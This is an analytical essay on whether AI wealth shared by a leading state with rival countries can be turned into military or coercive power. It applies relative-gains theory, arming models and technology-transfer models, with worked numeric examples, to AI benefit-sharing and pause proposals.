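# Can shared AI wealth be kept from becoming military and coercive power?

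## What does it mean for shared AI wealth to be convertible into power?

Advanced AI may bring very large incomes to the few states that lead in it. Researchers, companies and governments have proposed ways for those states to share some of the gains abroad, mostly to help poorer countries grow. A smaller set of proposals is strategic. In these, the leading state would pay others, including rivals, to join an agreement or stay out of a race. Paying a rival raises a particular difficulty because states can use wealth to build armies. Conversion means turning economic resources into military, intelligence or coercive capability. The more a payment contributes to conversion, the less it resembles an ordinary division of money.

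Suppose a state with a clear lead in AI offers five percent of its AI income every year to its main rival, and in return the rival stops training systems above an agreed level of capability. The treaty fixes the size of the payment but lets the rival decide how to spend it. Little changes for the rival's neighbours if the money goes to hospitals and pensions, but if it goes to missiles, they are less safe because of a deal they had no part in.

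The rival has a motive to buy missiles even if it has no aggressive plans. In *Agreements Have a Clock*, the economist Li Gan (2026) models a pause in frontier AI and finds that a government that restrains itself alone is exposed to progress elsewhere. The rival in the example gives up some security by stopping and receives money in exchange, so it may well want to spend some of that money on buying security back.

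The offer is hypothetical, but similar ones have been proposed. The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* presents its "Plan A" as a recommendation, not a prediction. In the plan, as Gan summarises it, the United States and China agree in 2029 to avoid a race to superintelligence, pause AI development in 2035 at the level of top human experts, and restart it in 2040. Other countries accept the rules in exchange for data centers on their territory, access to the AI systems and a share of future AI wealth, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026). In *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing*, Dennis, Manning and colleagues (2025) discuss something closer to an offer to a true rival. They suggest that a United States with an extremely dominant position in AI might share some benefits with competitor states, under restrictions and conditions, to reassure them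 that their basic economic and security interests will survive. They also expect such programmes to raise more political and security difficulties than sharing with anyone else.

### Latent, military and coercive power

The political scientist John Mearsheimer (2001), in *Wealth and Power*, distinguishes latent power from military power. Latent power is the wealth, population and technology that a state could use to build military force. Military power is the forces and weapons a state has, measured against those of its rivals. When Mearsheimer wrote, Japan had a large and wealthy economy but a small, relatively weak military. A payment of AI income adds to the recipient's latent power at once, but it adds to military power only if someone spends it on forces or weapons.

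Some wealth adds more to a state's latent power than other wealth. Mearsheimer is most concerned with "mobilizable" wealth, which a government can use to build forces. In a peasant economy, farmers eat much of what they grow, so that food counts toward national output but isn't available to the government. The same reasoning applies to how a leading state pays out a share. Money paid directly to a rival government is mobilizable immediately, while the same sum paid to that country's households is less so, though the government can tax it.

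Mearsheimer also uses wealth as a proxy for population, reasoning that only large populations produce great wealth. That assumption was safe in 2001 but looks less safe for an economy in which AI systems do much of the work, because a small country with a generous share of AI wealth might become far richer than its population would suggest. Whether it could then field a serious military is a separate question, but its latent power would no longer be easy to estimate from its population.

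Coercive power is the ability to make another party comply by threatening harm, whether by force or by cutting off something it needs. This is closer to the definition of the political scientist Robert Dahl, for whom A has power over B to the extent that A can get B to do something B would not otherwise do. Mearsheimer rejects Dahl's definition as a measure of the balance of power, partly because nobody can apply it until a contest is over and partly because weaker states sometimes win. His objection is fair if the aim is to count forces in advance, but a count of forces leaves out some of the risks to a recipient of AI wealth. Dennis and colleagues describe a state that comes to run its economy and public services on another country's AI systems. The supplier can then coerce that state without an army, by threatening to withdraw the systems unless it adopts certain policies.

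Economists use "guns and butter" as shorthand for resources spent on arms and resources spent on things people value for their own sake. A good is divisible, in the sense that matters here, if the parties can split it in any proportion and each side's share keeps its worth whatever the other side holds. Butter is divisible in this sense, since two rivals can both double their consumption and both live better. Military advantage is not, because it is relative. If both rivals double their armies, neither gains on the other, and if one pulls ahead, the other falls behind by the same amount. Money can be spent on either guns or butter, so a share of AI income starts out as a divisible good but may stop being one if the recipient spends it on arms.

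### From a gain to a shift in the balance

Whether a payment changes the balance of power depends on four things: how much of the gain goes to arms, how efficiently that spending becomes capability, how long that takes, and how rivals respond. The arming share is the fraction of an economic gain that its recipient spends on military capability. Because it covers only the extra money, it can differ from the share of the existing budget that goes to defence. One government might spend a windfall on schools, while another that feels threatened might put most of it into air defence. Mearsheimer gives this variation in how much of their wealth states devote to force as one reason rich states are not always strong. A main example is nineteenth-century Britain, which spent a smaller part of its wealth on defence than any other great power.

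Efficiency also matters because the same money buys very different amounts of fighting power depending on who spends it and on what. In 1942, by Mearsheimer's figures, Germany and the Soviet Union each put a little over 60 percent of national income into the war, but the much poorer Soviet economy built more than twice as many tanks. A large navy is of limited use against a rival whose strength is on land, so a state can spend heavily on one and still leave a particular neighbour about as safe as before.

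A rough calculation with invented numbers shows how the links combine. The capability a recipient adds each year is its yearly gain, times the arming share, times its efficiency, which is the capability it gets as a fraction of what a well-run military would get for the same money. With a gain of $100 billion, an arming share of a tenth and an efficiency of one half, the recipient spends $10 billion on arms and adds $5 billion worth of capability a year. What its neighbours must spend to stay level depends on the offset cost, which is what a state must spend to cancel the effect of one unit of a rival's new arms. If fifty cents of defence cancels a dollar of offence, they need $2.5 billion a year. If it takes two dollars, they need $10 billion, as much as the recipient spent on arms.

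Because the terms multiply, a very low value for any one of them makes the result small, but an enormous G can make it large even when another term is small. Plan A's scenario has AI driving double-digit and even triple-digit yearly growth. At that scale, an arming share that would look modest today could be worth more than a present-day defence budget.

The sum leaves out time, which may be the link that AI changes most. A response protects a rival only if it arrives before the new capability does. Gan uses a "response window", the time a country has to act once the other side secretly breaks a pause. In the model's main example, a follower six months behind needs 12 months to catch a leader that has stopped. Two years into the pause, it needs only 5.74 months because computing power has kept growing. These numbers are scenario inputs, not estimates for any real country, and they concern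 AI research rather than military hardware such as tanks. But they show that the time available to respond can shrink even while both sides keep to the pause.

Rivals sometimes react before a state has turned its new wealth into military power. Mearsheimer points out that American leaders in the Cold War worried about Soviet economic growth and scientific achievement themselves, because these were signs of what the Soviet Union might later build. A neighbour may therefore start arming just because it sees that a state will receive a large payment. The recipient then has a reason to raise an arming share that it had meant to keep low.

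### What a leading state could share

Income is only one of the things that could be shared. Dennis and colleagues, writing for the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a research institute, sort the options by stage of AI production: inputs, systems, or profits.

Development resources are the inputs for building AI, such as computing power (specialised chips and the data centers that house them), technical talent, data, and knowledge of how to train a model. A giver can hand over chips, or rent out time on its own machines and withdraw access later. These inputs depend on one another, so a large supply of chips does little for a country without engineers who can use them. This is a drawback for a development programme, but it could be a safeguard for a leader worried about a rival, albeit a weak one if the rival already has the engineers.

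Access to AI systems means use of the finished product. People can get it through an ordinary application or through an application programming interface (API), which lets outside software send requests to a model on the provider's machines. A provider can also openly release the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, so that anyone who has them can run and modify it. These three routes leave the provider with very different amounts of control. It can monitor use of an API and cut it off, but it cannot recall weights once people have copied them.

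Financial proceeds are the profits from AI. AI companies might pledge to share part of any profits above a very high threshold, as in a proposal called the Windfall Clause. Governments might tax AI income and enlarge their aid budgets, or a global fund might buy shares in AI firms and pay dividends abroad. Dennis and colleagues consider money the most flexible of the three, since the recipient can use it to buy AI resources, AI access or things unrelated to AI. But a rival can buy only what others will sell it. The United States already restricts exports of advanced AI chips, so a rival with large AI dividends might still be unable to buy the most useful items.

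GovAI's classification belongs to a debate mainly about poorer countries. It sorts shares by what the giver hands over, whereas a security ministry would sort them by what the recipient could do next. Wiaterek and Snoeij (2025), in *The Politics of AI Benefit-Sharing*, object that what is called "sharing" may amount to dependency. They also observe that governments hold back from sharing because AI has both civilian and military uses.

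### Benefit-sharing and power-sharing

One proposal in the same debate is an attempt to draw the security ministry's line by separating benefit-sharing from power-sharing. Benefit-sharing leaves the balance of power between giver and recipient roughly as it was, while power-sharing changes it by significantly strengthening the recipient. Monetary aid, energy infrastructure and monitored access to a model normally count as benefit-sharing. Giving the recipient a frontier model's weights, offensive military technology, or a veto over how the leader develops its next system counts as power-sharing.

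The proposal's author admits that the line between sharing benefits and sharing power is blurred, since a very lucrative payment that the giver cannot revoke already starts to look like power-sharing. Money is the standard example of a mere benefit, so if a large and permanent enough sum changes the balance of power, the line cannot be drawn between kinds of goods, and no list of approved items will keep a giver on the right side of it. The distinction has to depend on size, duration and revocability, and on the four links, because a payment shifts the balance only to the extent that those links turn it into power.

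A leader that can stop payments to a rival at will has less to fear from the rival's arsenal, but it can also threaten the rival with stopping them. A leader assessing its own position could therefore count the share as benefit-sharing even if the rival saw it as a loss of independence.

The same proposal also acknowledges that a rival giving up its own advanced AI programme may find benefits inadequate, because the leader could later break the deal, keep the technology and leave it with nothing. The rival might agree only in exchange for a share of real power. So the more a leader asks of a rival, the less likely it is that harmless sharing will be enough.

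### Quick, slow, or dependent on the terms

People who study AI and the balance of power disagree about how readily shared AI wealth converts into power, and they give three answers. The most alarming is that conversion is quick and general. An OpenAI paper on international security argues that general-purpose technologies and long-run shifts in economic strength have often moved the balance of power more than particular weapons have. One of its examples is the marine chronometer, a device for commercial navigation that gave navies precise longitude and so exposed nations that had been safe from them. On this view, a rule against spending the money on arms would not remove the danger, because civilian strength shifts the balance by itself. Plan A seems to take the same view. Astral Codex Ten explains the worry that if the United States grew at 150 percent a year and China at 100 percent,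 the American economy would gain a ninefold lead in a decade and could crush its rival. The plan therefore confines AI-assisted growth to special zones that all parties can observe.

The historical examples support "general" better than "quick" because they are long-run shifts. The case for speed rests on forecasts of extraordinary growth and on a feedback loop in which AI accelerates AI development and gives the leading state a massive technological advantage in a short time. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) lists this loop among the threats to strategic stability.

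Others hold that conversion into power is slow and incomplete. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, makes this argument about artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people can. CNAS (2026) argues that building AGI would not automatically make the United States or China dominant, because the state would still have to apply it, and sometimes the conversion could prove unworkable. If that is true of the country that owns the technology, it should be truer of one that receives only a share of the income. Mearsheimer's gap between wealth and force supports the same view. But even slow conversion matters in an arrangement meant to last for decades, and a recipient with a guaranteed income can wait.

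The last answer is that whether shared AI wealth can be converted into power depends on what the leader shares and under what limits. The *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* proposals describe devices on AI chips that enforce agreed rules about how the chips are used. With these devices, a leader could let its model run on another state's hardware and still be confident that the other state could not alter the model, pass it on or remove its safeguards. The *AI Benefit-Sharing Framework*, from Oxford's AI governance initiative, combines redistribution and technology transfer with a bar on the spread of dangerous capabilities. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) argues that if states need a visible build-out to turn AI into military advantage, an agreement that targets the build-out could preserve a rough military balance and be fairly easy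 to verify.

This answer is the most attractive of the three for anyone who wants a deal, but its terms are the hardest to write because the limits have to hold as the technology improves. As the same work acknowledges, better algorithms produce more capability from the same inputs over time, so an amount of computing power that is harmless when the parties sign may be enough for something dangerous a few years later.

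## When should a state fear a rival's economic gain?

Before the First World War, Britain traded heavily with Germany while preparing to fight it. German industry imported food and raw materials from Britain's colonies and borrowed from London banks, and its growth supported a naval build-up that alarmed the British government, as Garfinkel, Syropoulos and Zylkin recount in *Prudence versus Predation and the Gains from Trade* (2022). British shipbuilders also used German sheet metal. Trade between the two countries had nearly doubled since 1900 and was still accelerating in 1913. It made both countries richer, but Germany spent some of its gain on warships. Whether Britain was better off overall depends on how much Germany spent this way and how much Britain had to spend in response.

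### The relative-gains argument

The case for refusing such trade comes from the realist school of international relations, which treats security as a state's first concern. Realists start from anarchy, meaning that no higher authority protects states or enforces their agreements. Kenneth Waltz argued in 1979 that a state in this position must ask both whether a deal makes it richer and which side gains more, since the side that gains more could use the difference to harm the other. How much a state gains compared with its rival, rather than how much it gains in total, is called its relative gain.

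Joseph Grieco modeled a state's satisfaction with a deal as V − k(W − V), where V is the state's own payoff, W is its partner's, and k measures how much the state minds its partner gaining more. Suppose a state gains 4 and its partner gains 10. If k is one half, the deal is worth 1 and the state accepts. If k is 1, the deal is worth −2 and the state refuses, even though the deal would make it richer. Grieco expected k to be higher between old enemies than between allies.

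Joanne Gowa argued that trade raises a country's real income, which frees resources for its military. Trade with an ally therefore strengthens a state's own side, while trade with an adversary strengthens forces it may have to fight. Trading firms have no reason to consider these effects on security, so governments have to.

A state may have reason to fear a rival's gain even if the rival isn't hostile now. The rival's government or aims could change, and it would still have the gain to spend. This makes the argument hard to dismiss when the gain is a long-lasting share of AI income.

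Grieco's k assumes the fear it is meant to explain. *Absolute and Relative Gains in International Relations Theory* (Powell, 1991) removes it. The states in Powell's game care only about their own payoffs, but the one that gains more from cooperating may later be able to use its lead to attack the other. If war would bring such heavy losses that neither would attack however large the gap, each accepts any deal that makes it richer. If the losses would be small enough for a lead to make an attack worthwhile, the state that would fall behind refuses. The states' preferences are the same in both cases, and only the usefulness of force differs. By this reasoning, two states that can destroy each other have less to fear from unequal gains, unless one can use its gains to protect itself from destruction.

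The terms "absolute gains" and "relative gains" also cause confusion when states divide something of fixed size. *'Absolute Gains or Relative Gains' Kind of Misses the Point* (2024) cites a dispute between India and China in which China kept what it held. India's loss was relative by definition, however much goodwill followed. AI income is different because the total can grow, so both sides can gain in absolute terms while the balance between them shifts.

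### A peace that both sides pay for

Powell (1993) went on to model the spending decision itself in *Guns, Butter, and Anarchy*. Two states face each other indefinitely. Each repeatedly decides how to divide its limited resources between arms and the things it values for their own sake, and whether to attack. Arms improve a state's odds in a war. A state that wins removes the threat and no longer has to pay for defence against it.

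A state therefore compares two futures. In one it lives with its rival and pays for arms every year. In the other it fights, suffers the damage of war, and either wins or loses everything. Peace lasts if both states prefer the first.

Suppose each of two states has an income of 100 a year, and a war between them would destroy a fifth of their combined income, leaving 160 for the winner. If they are equally armed, each has an even chance of winning, so war would bring each an average of 80 a year. If each spends 10 on arms, peace leaves it with 90, which is more than war would bring. A state would gain by attacking only if its chance of winning were above 90/160, or about 56 percent. To deter an attack, each state needs enough arms to keep the other's chance of winning below that figure.

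If the arms needed for deterrence cost 20 a year instead, peace is worth only 80, the same as war, and even a slight advantage to either would decide the choice. Arms spending therefore has a lower limit, below which an attack becomes tempting, and an upper limit, above which peace is worth less than war. Powell (2006) later treated this comparison, between the cost of deterring a threat and the expected cost of eliminating it, as a separate cause of war.

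Powell's 1993 model has a peaceful equilibrium under suitable conditions, though both states still pay for arms. He found one pair of peaceful payoffs that both states prefer to any other, and concluded that the whole problem of absolute and relative gains is "superfluous". A state in this model minds its rival's gain only if the gain forces it to spend more on deterrence or makes war more likely, since it does not envy the rival's consumption.

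James Fearon argues in *Cooperation, Conflict, and the Costs of Anarchy* (2018) that arms are useful even when nobody attacks, because they give a state more influence in everyday disputes. States can agree to limit their forces, but if they cut them below some level, one state would do better by attacking. Fearon calls this limit the war constraint. Anarchy therefore leads states to spend on arms even in peacetime, and extra income for one side can increase that spending for both.

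### Arming in reply

James Morrow objects that the relative-gains argument ignores the threatened state's ability to use its own gain from trade to pay for arms. In *When Do "Relative Gains" Impede Trade?* (1997), he concludes that a state is better off trading as long as it doesn't have to spend its whole gain on the military. It would have to do so only if the gains were split very unequally or states put a large fraction of them into arms.

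Suppose a deal gives state A a gain of 4 and state B a gain of 10. B spends 20 percent of its gain on arms, which is 2. If A can match B unit for unit, A also spends 2 and keeps 2. A is then as secure as before and richer, even though B gained more than twice as much. If B instead spends 50 percent of its gain on arms, A needs 5 to match it but has gained only 4, so A would have done better without the deal.

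The general rule is that A still benefits if

**A's gain > arming share × offset cost × B's gain.**

The arming share here is B's, and the offset cost is A's. The table shows what A has left after restoring the balance, when the gains are 4 and 10.

| B's arming share | Offset cost 0.5 | Offset cost 1 | Offset cost 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 3.5 | 3 | 2 |
| 20% | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| 50% | 1.5 | −1 | −6 |

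Most states spend so little on arms in peacetime that Morrow's conclusion seems to hold easily. *Arming in the Global Economy* (Garfinkel, Syropoulos and Yotov, 2019) cites estimates that military spending in 2017 was 1.9 percent of national output in China, 3.1 percent in the United States and 10 percent in Saudi Arabia. If B spent 10 percent of its gain on arms, and A could match that spending unit for unit, A would lose from the deal only if B gained more than ten times as much as A. If B spent a little over 60 percent, as Germany and the Soviet Union did in 1942, A would need a gain at least three-fifths the size of B's to avoid losing from the deal. But these are shares of whole economies, and a state may spend a different share of a new gain on arms.

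When A makes a payment instead of trading, its gain is the value of what it gets in return minus what it pays. A leader that values a halt in its rival's AI programme at 14 and pays 10 for it gains 4, which puts it in the position of state A above. A leader that gets nothing in return for its money cannot satisfy the rule. Neither can a neighbour outside the deal, because it gains nothing and so loses as soon as the recipient spends anything on arms that threaten it.

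The rule also treats B's arming share as fixed, but B may respond to A's response. In the example with a 20 percent share, suppose B adds half a unit for every unit A adds. A matches B's first 2 units, B adds 1, A matches that, B adds a half, and so on. Each ends up spending 4 units, which uses up A's entire gain, although B set out to spend only a fifth of its own. A therefore needs to estimate B's arming share after both sides have reacted.

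### Costly offence, compounding gains and hidden arms

The rule is least reliable where offence is inexpensive relative to defence. If the offset cost is 2, A's surplus in the example disappears at an arming share of 20 percent. *The Offense-Defense Balance and The Costs of Anarchy* (Bressler, Trager and Dafoe, 2024) models two states that choose their arms and then decide whether to attack. In the model, states do best when defence has a large advantage, because a small force is enough to deter an attack. As the advantage shifts toward offence, their welfare falls and then partly recovers.

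The simple rule misses that recovery because it assumes A will restore the old balance at any price, so A's losses keep growing with the offset cost. A real state might at some point stop trying to match its rival and spend its money elsewhere. The rule is still a reasonable guide to whether A can afford to keep the balance it had, which a leader considering a payment would presumably want to know first.

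The offset cost also depends on what A is trying to preserve. Say A has 30 units of arms, B has 10, and B adds one. A needs to add one unit to keep its margin of 20, but three to stay three times as strong. A leader that measures its safety by the ratio of its arms to its rival's therefore faces an offset cost equal to that ratio, even before accounting for whether the weapons favour offence or defence. In the running example, that cuts the highest arming share A can tolerate from 40 percent to about 13 percent.

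If the gains compound, a deal that passes the test at signing can fail it later, even if neither side breaks a promise. Suppose B's gain of 10 grows by 20 percent a year and A's gain of 4 grows by 5 percent, with an arming share of 20 percent and an offset cost of 1. A comes out ahead for the first six years. In year seven, matching B's new arms costs A more than it gains, and the shortfall widens from then on.

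States accumulate arms as well as income. The model in *Arming and Arms Races* (Fearon 2011) lets weapons accumulate from one period to the next, unlike earlier formal models such as Powell's (1993). In one outcome, two equal states build up their forces until neither could gain enough of an advantage to attack through a "break out", a single period of rapid arming. After that they are stable. Large existing forces can be reassuring here because one year's production changes the balance less. A new kind of weapon doesn't offer this reassurance, because nobody has a stock of it yet.

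The analysis so far assumes that A sees what B buys soon enough to respond. If B's arms are hidden, A has to prepare for what B might have bought. In the earlier example, A gains 4, B gains 10, and the offset cost is 1. If B spends 20 percent of its gain on arms but A cannot rule out 50 percent, a cautious A spends 5 when 2 would have been enough. A then loses 1 from a deal that should have left it with 2, and B, seeing A's forces grow, may decide that it should have spent 50 percent. Reliable inspection would save A 3 units, three-quarters of its gain.

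Late information has a similar effect, because the longer B can arm before A notices, the bigger the break-out that A's standing forces have to withstand. Gan describes the same problem in AI research, where a country must catch up within a "response window" after a rival secretly breaks a pause. The rule can also fail when A shares technology instead of income, since technology that directly improves weapons can strengthen B even if B doesn't spend a larger share of its income on its military.

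### Trading with a weaker rival

Garfinkel and colleagues reach a less comfortable conclusion than Morrow, at least for a state much larger than its rival. Their model has two countries and two periods. In the first period, which is peaceful, each country divides its income between consumption, saving and arms. The second period carries a known chance of conflict. If conflict occurs, what both countries' savings have produced goes into one pool, which they divide according to their arms. Otherwise, each country keeps what its own savings have produced. In the simplest version, a country with two-thirds of the arms takes two-thirds of the pool.

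The smaller country has a strong reason to arm. Most of the savings at stake in a conflict would come from the larger country, so spending on weapons gives the smaller one a claim on those savings, while anything it saves itself might be lost. The paper's main illustration uses settings that include a 90 percent chance of conflict. With those settings, the equations can be applied to two countries that don't trade, one nine times the size of the other. The smaller country then spends about 37 percent of its income on arms and saves 6 percent, while the larger spends 11 percent on arms and saves 44 percent.

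Trade makes both countries richer, but it helps the smaller one far more, by giving it access to goods it could not make at home. At the same settings, trade raises the larger country's income by about 6 percent and the smaller country's by about 84 percent. Both then buy more arms. The larger country's share of a contested pool drops from roughly 73 percent to 67 percent, and this loss almost exactly cancels its economic benefit. If the gap in size were wider, the larger country would prefer not to trade.

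This result is compatible with Morrow's, despite the apparent contradiction. Shares of the pool depend on the ratio of arms, so the larger country faces the high offset cost of a leader protecting a ratio. Its own gain is also small. The inequality includes both conditions, which are most likely to occur together in trade with a much weaker rival.

One of the paper's results applies more directly to payments because it covers a rise in a country's income from any source. Such a rise leaves the other country worse off only if the country getting richer is small enough by comparison. When the two are closer in size, the other country benefits, even though a near-equal might seem the more frightening rival. This is because a country's saving grows faster than its arming as it gets richer, and the other country can hope to seize some of those savings in a conflict.

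That last step is open to some doubt because, in the basic model, conflict redistributes output without destroying any, and neither country can wipe out the other. A government worried about losing a war outright would take little comfort from its rival's larger savings. Garfinkel and colleagues also analyze a version in which a fraction of each country's output is secure from its rival. The pattern of arming and saving still holds, but the model is still about dividing wealth. The positive result for near-equals also leaves out the cost of the payment itself, which a leader would have to subtract from any benefit.

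The possibility of later trade weakens the case for refusal, because a rival that grows now becomes a more valuable partner. If the gains from trade are large enough, there may be no cases in which the larger country refuses. A lower chance of conflict usually weakens the case for refusal too.

History offers some loose support for the model by Garfinkel and colleagues. Britain and Germany were close in economic size before 1914, both gained a lot, and they kept trading. The relationship between the United States and Japan was more lopsided. Between 1937 and 1940, Japan imported 90 percent of its petroleum, and about two-thirds of those imports came from the United States. Between 1939 and 1941, the United States cut its trade with Japan by more than half and doubled its own military spending. It later moved faster against the Soviet Union, and by 1949 had designed export controls to hold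 back the "war potential" of Eastern Europe. Its allies began to relax their own restrictions in 1954, once the fear of open war had passed. Garfinkel and colleagues do not claim that these cases prove their model, and the Japanese case shows one of its limits. The model treats the chance of conflict as fixed, but Japan attacked the United States after the embargo had tightened, so denying a rival its gain may itself make war more likely.

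How countries trade can also change how much a rival wants to arm. In *Arming in the Global Economy*, two countries compete for a resource that both use to produce goods. If they trade with each other, seizing more of the resource reduces what the rival can produce and export, which raises the price of one's own imports, so each has less reason to arm. If both instead sell the same good to a third country, damaging the rival's production raises the price of one's own exports, and the incentive to arm grows. Data from around the end of the Cold War fit this pattern. Countries that traded more with their rivals spent less on their militaries, while those that traded more with friendly countries spent more.

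A share of AI income could create some of the same restraint, because the recipient would lose money by damaging the economy that pays it. But the effect would be weak by itself, because a rival entitled to five percent of the leader's AI income would lose only $5 billion for every $100 billion of that income it destroyed.

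## Does it matter whether the shared technology can also make weapons?

A leading state could give its rival technology instead of income. It gives up less in one respect, because it keeps the technology it shares, unlike money. But technology can also make everything the recipient already owns more productive, including its weapons factories. The worry is greatest for dual-use technology, which raises both civilian and weapons output. The United States imposed sanctions on China in 2020 partly over such technology, broadened them in 2021, and in October 2022 restricted sales of semiconductor technology with military applications.

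Camacho, Garfinkel and colleagues (2022), in *Output Insecurity and Ownership Disputes as Barriers to Technology Diffusion*, ask when it makes sense to block this kind of transfer. They find that dual-use technology and technology that helps only civilian production have nearly opposite effects on arming.

### Guns, butter and a contested pool

The model has two countries, a technology leader and a technology laggard. The leader decides whether to offer its technology, and the laggard then decides whether to accept it. Both countries then simultaneously divide their resources between guns and butter, each trying to end up with as much butter as possible.

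A country does not necessarily keep the butter it makes. Output security is the fraction of a country's output that a rival cannot seize or extort. The rest of both countries' butter goes into a common pool, which they divide in proportion to their guns, as in the simplest version of Garfinkel, Syropoulos and Zylkin's trade model. If s is output security, each country's payoff is

**s × its own butter + (1 − s) × its share of all guns × all butter.**

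Camacho and colleagues point out that the same formula can describe looting or a war in which the winner takes the whole pool and guns set the odds. Dividing the pool can also stand for a bargain made under threat. If all output were secure, neither country would build guns and the leader would lose nothing by giving its technology away, so every objection to sharing in this model comes from the insecurity of output.

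### Technology with military uses

Dual-use technology multiplies a country's resources before the country divides them, which gives it more to spend on guns and butter alike. Call the result its capacity. If the two countries are equally good at turning capacity into butter, both build the same number of guns:

**guns of each country = ¼ × (1 − s) × (leader's capacity + laggard's capacity).**

Both sides therefore arm more when the laggard's technology improves. The formula applies only if the laggard can produce that many guns. If its capacity is below (1 − s)/(3 + s) of the leader's, which is a third when no output is secure, it puts all its capacity into guns and lives on what it seizes from the leader.

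Suppose the leader's capacity is 1, the laggard's is 0.2, and no output is secure. The formula gives 0.30 guns each, which is more than the laggard can make, so the laggard builds 0.20 guns and no butter. The leader's best reply is about 0.29 guns. It makes 0.71 butter and keeps 59 percent of it, or 0.42. Now suppose the leader shares technology that raises the laggard's capacity to 0.6. Each side builds 0.40 guns. The leader makes 0.60 butter, the laggard makes 0.20, and they split the total equally. Sharing therefore raises total butter from 0.71 to 0.80 but lowers the leader's payoff from 0.42 to 0.40.

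If 80 percent of output is secure, the same transfer raises the leader's payoff from 0.86 to 0.88. Guns can then capture so little output that each country builds only 0.06 before the transfer and 0.08 after. The laggard puts half of its new capacity into guns when no output is secure, but only a twentieth when 80 percent is. The share of new capacity that goes into guns, which is a given in Morrow's rule, depends in this model on how much output can be seized.

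The size of the transfer also matters, and a larger transfer can be better for the leader. With no secure output, the leader's payoff falls from 1 to a third as the laggard's capacity rises from nothing to a third, because the laggard puts every addition into guns. Past that point the laggard starts making butter, and the leader's payoff climbs back to 0.50 when the two are equal. A leader facing a laggard at 0.2 would therefore lose by raising it to 0.6 but gain by raising it to 1. If the laggard started below one-eighth of the leader's capacity, the leader would refuse even a full transfer.

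Camacho and colleagues call this a "low-technology trap" because the countries furthest behind are the most likely to stay behind. The trap widens if a laggard can use only part of the technology. If the laggard could reach only 0.6, the leader would refuse whenever the laggard started below 0.225, and if it could reach only a third, the leader would always refuse. More output security shrinks the trap. At 80 percent security, the leader refuses a full transfer only to a laggard with less than about 2 percent of the leader's capacity.

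Better security alone would hurt a laggard that lives off the pool. For a laggard at 0.2, moving from no security to 80 percent cuts its payoff from 0.29 to 0.22, while the leader's payoff doubles. If the technology comes with the security, the laggard ends up with 0.56 and both gain. But almost all of the leader's benefit comes from the security, so a leader that had secured its output first would have little reason to hand over the technology afterwards, and none if the handover took more than 0.02 off its payoff.

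### Technology for civilian use only

Civilian technology changes what a country gives up when it arms. A laggard that is bad at making butter loses little by moving workers into weapons production. As it gets better at making butter, it gives up more butter for each gun, so it builds fewer guns. The leader gives up the same amount of butter per gun as before, but the pool grows, so it builds more.

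With equal resources of 1 and no secure output, the arming formula is

**a country's guns = (b₁ + b₂) / (2 × (its own b + √(b₁ × b₂))),**

where b₁ and b₂ are the two countries' productivities in butter. It holds as long as the laggard is at least about 17 percent as productive as the leader. Below that, the laggard makes only guns.

If the leader's productivity is 1 and the laggard's is 0.25, the laggard builds 0.83 guns and the leader 0.42, so the less productive country has two-thirds of the guns. The leader makes over 90 percent of the butter but gets a payoff of only 0.21. If the leader shares its technology fully, the laggard cuts its guns to 0.50, the leader raises its own to 0.50, and the leader's payoff rises to 0.50. Total guns fall from 1.25 to 1, and the laggard gains too.

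In this model a civilian transfer never makes the leader worse off, but it can hurt the laggard, which might therefore refuse it. Suppose 45 percent of output is secure and the laggard's productivity is only 0.02. The laggard spends everything on guns, the leader builds hardly any, and the laggard takes 95 percent of the pool. If a transfer raises the laggard's productivity to 0.2, the laggard cuts its guns by almost half while the leader roughly triples its own. The laggard's share of the pool drops to 77 percent, and its payoff falls from 0.50 to 0.44.

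This is also a low-technology trap, but the leader can do more about it. The laggard refuses only because the improvement is too small to make up for the lost leverage. Technology that brought the laggard level with the leader would raise its payoff to about 0.73, so the leader could remove the trap by helping it use the technology fully.

The refusal example is extreme, since few countries live almost entirely by taking from a richer one, but a milder version of the motive seems plausible. A government whose influence rests on its ability to threaten others may hesitate to build an economy that would suffer if it threatened them.

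Camacho and colleagues also consider technology that improves only weapons. The laggard always wants it, but the leader always loses by sharing it. The table includes an example of this alongside the earlier ones. Arms spending is the capacity a country puts into guns, and each entry shows the position before and after the transfer.

| Technology shared | Secure output | Laggard's level (leader = 1) | Leader's arms spending | Laggard's arms spending | Leader's payoff | Laggard's payoff |
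|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dual-use | 0% | 0.2 → 0.6 | 0.29 → 0.40 | 0.20 → 0.40 | 0.42 → 0.40 | 0.29 → 0.40 |
| Dual-use | 80% | 0.2 → 0.6 | 0.06 → 0.08 | 0.06 → 0.08 | 0.86 → 0.88 | 0.22 → 0.56 |
| Civilian | 0% | 0.25 → 1 | 0.42 → 0.50 | 0.83 → 0.50 | 0.21 → 0.50 | 0.42 → 0.50 |
| Civilian | 45% | 0.02 → 0.2 | 0.05 → 0.16 | 1.00 → 0.53 | 0.45 → 0.50 | 0.50 → 0.44 |
| Weapons only | 0% | 0.25 → 1 | 0.33 → 0.50 | 0.67 → 0.50 | 0.67 → 0.50 | 0.33 → 0.50 |

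The leader's payoffs include butter that it takes from the laggard, which makes dual-use transfers look better than they might to a real government. In the case with 80 percent security, the leader keeps about 0.85 of its own butter before the transfer and 0.83 after it. Its payoff rises only because it takes more of the laggard's butter. A leader that armed as the model predicts, but cared only about protecting what it produces, would lose slightly from the transfer. Such a leader would still gain in the civilian case with no secure output, where it keeps 0.19 of its own butter before the transfer and 0.25 after it.

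### Paying a rival instead

Sharing AI income transfers resources from the leader to the rival. In a model with the same contest over a pool, Garfinkel and Syropoulos (2021), in *Self-enforcing peace agreements that preserve the status quo*, find that moving resources from one country to the other during a conflict leaves both sides' arming unchanged, provided neither is so poor that it spends everything on guns. This is because guns in the dual-use formula depend on the two countries' combined capacity, which a technology transfer changes but a payment does not. A country poor enough to spend everything on guns spends the payment on guns too.

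Payments look better in models where countries can choose not to fight. In *Peace agreements without commitment* (Beviá and Corchón, 2009), a rich and a poor country can make transfers and then decide whether to go to war. They build arms only if there is a war, and the winner takes everything that is left. No court or treaty enforces peace, but a transfer can still prevent war because it gives the poor country more to lose and less to win.

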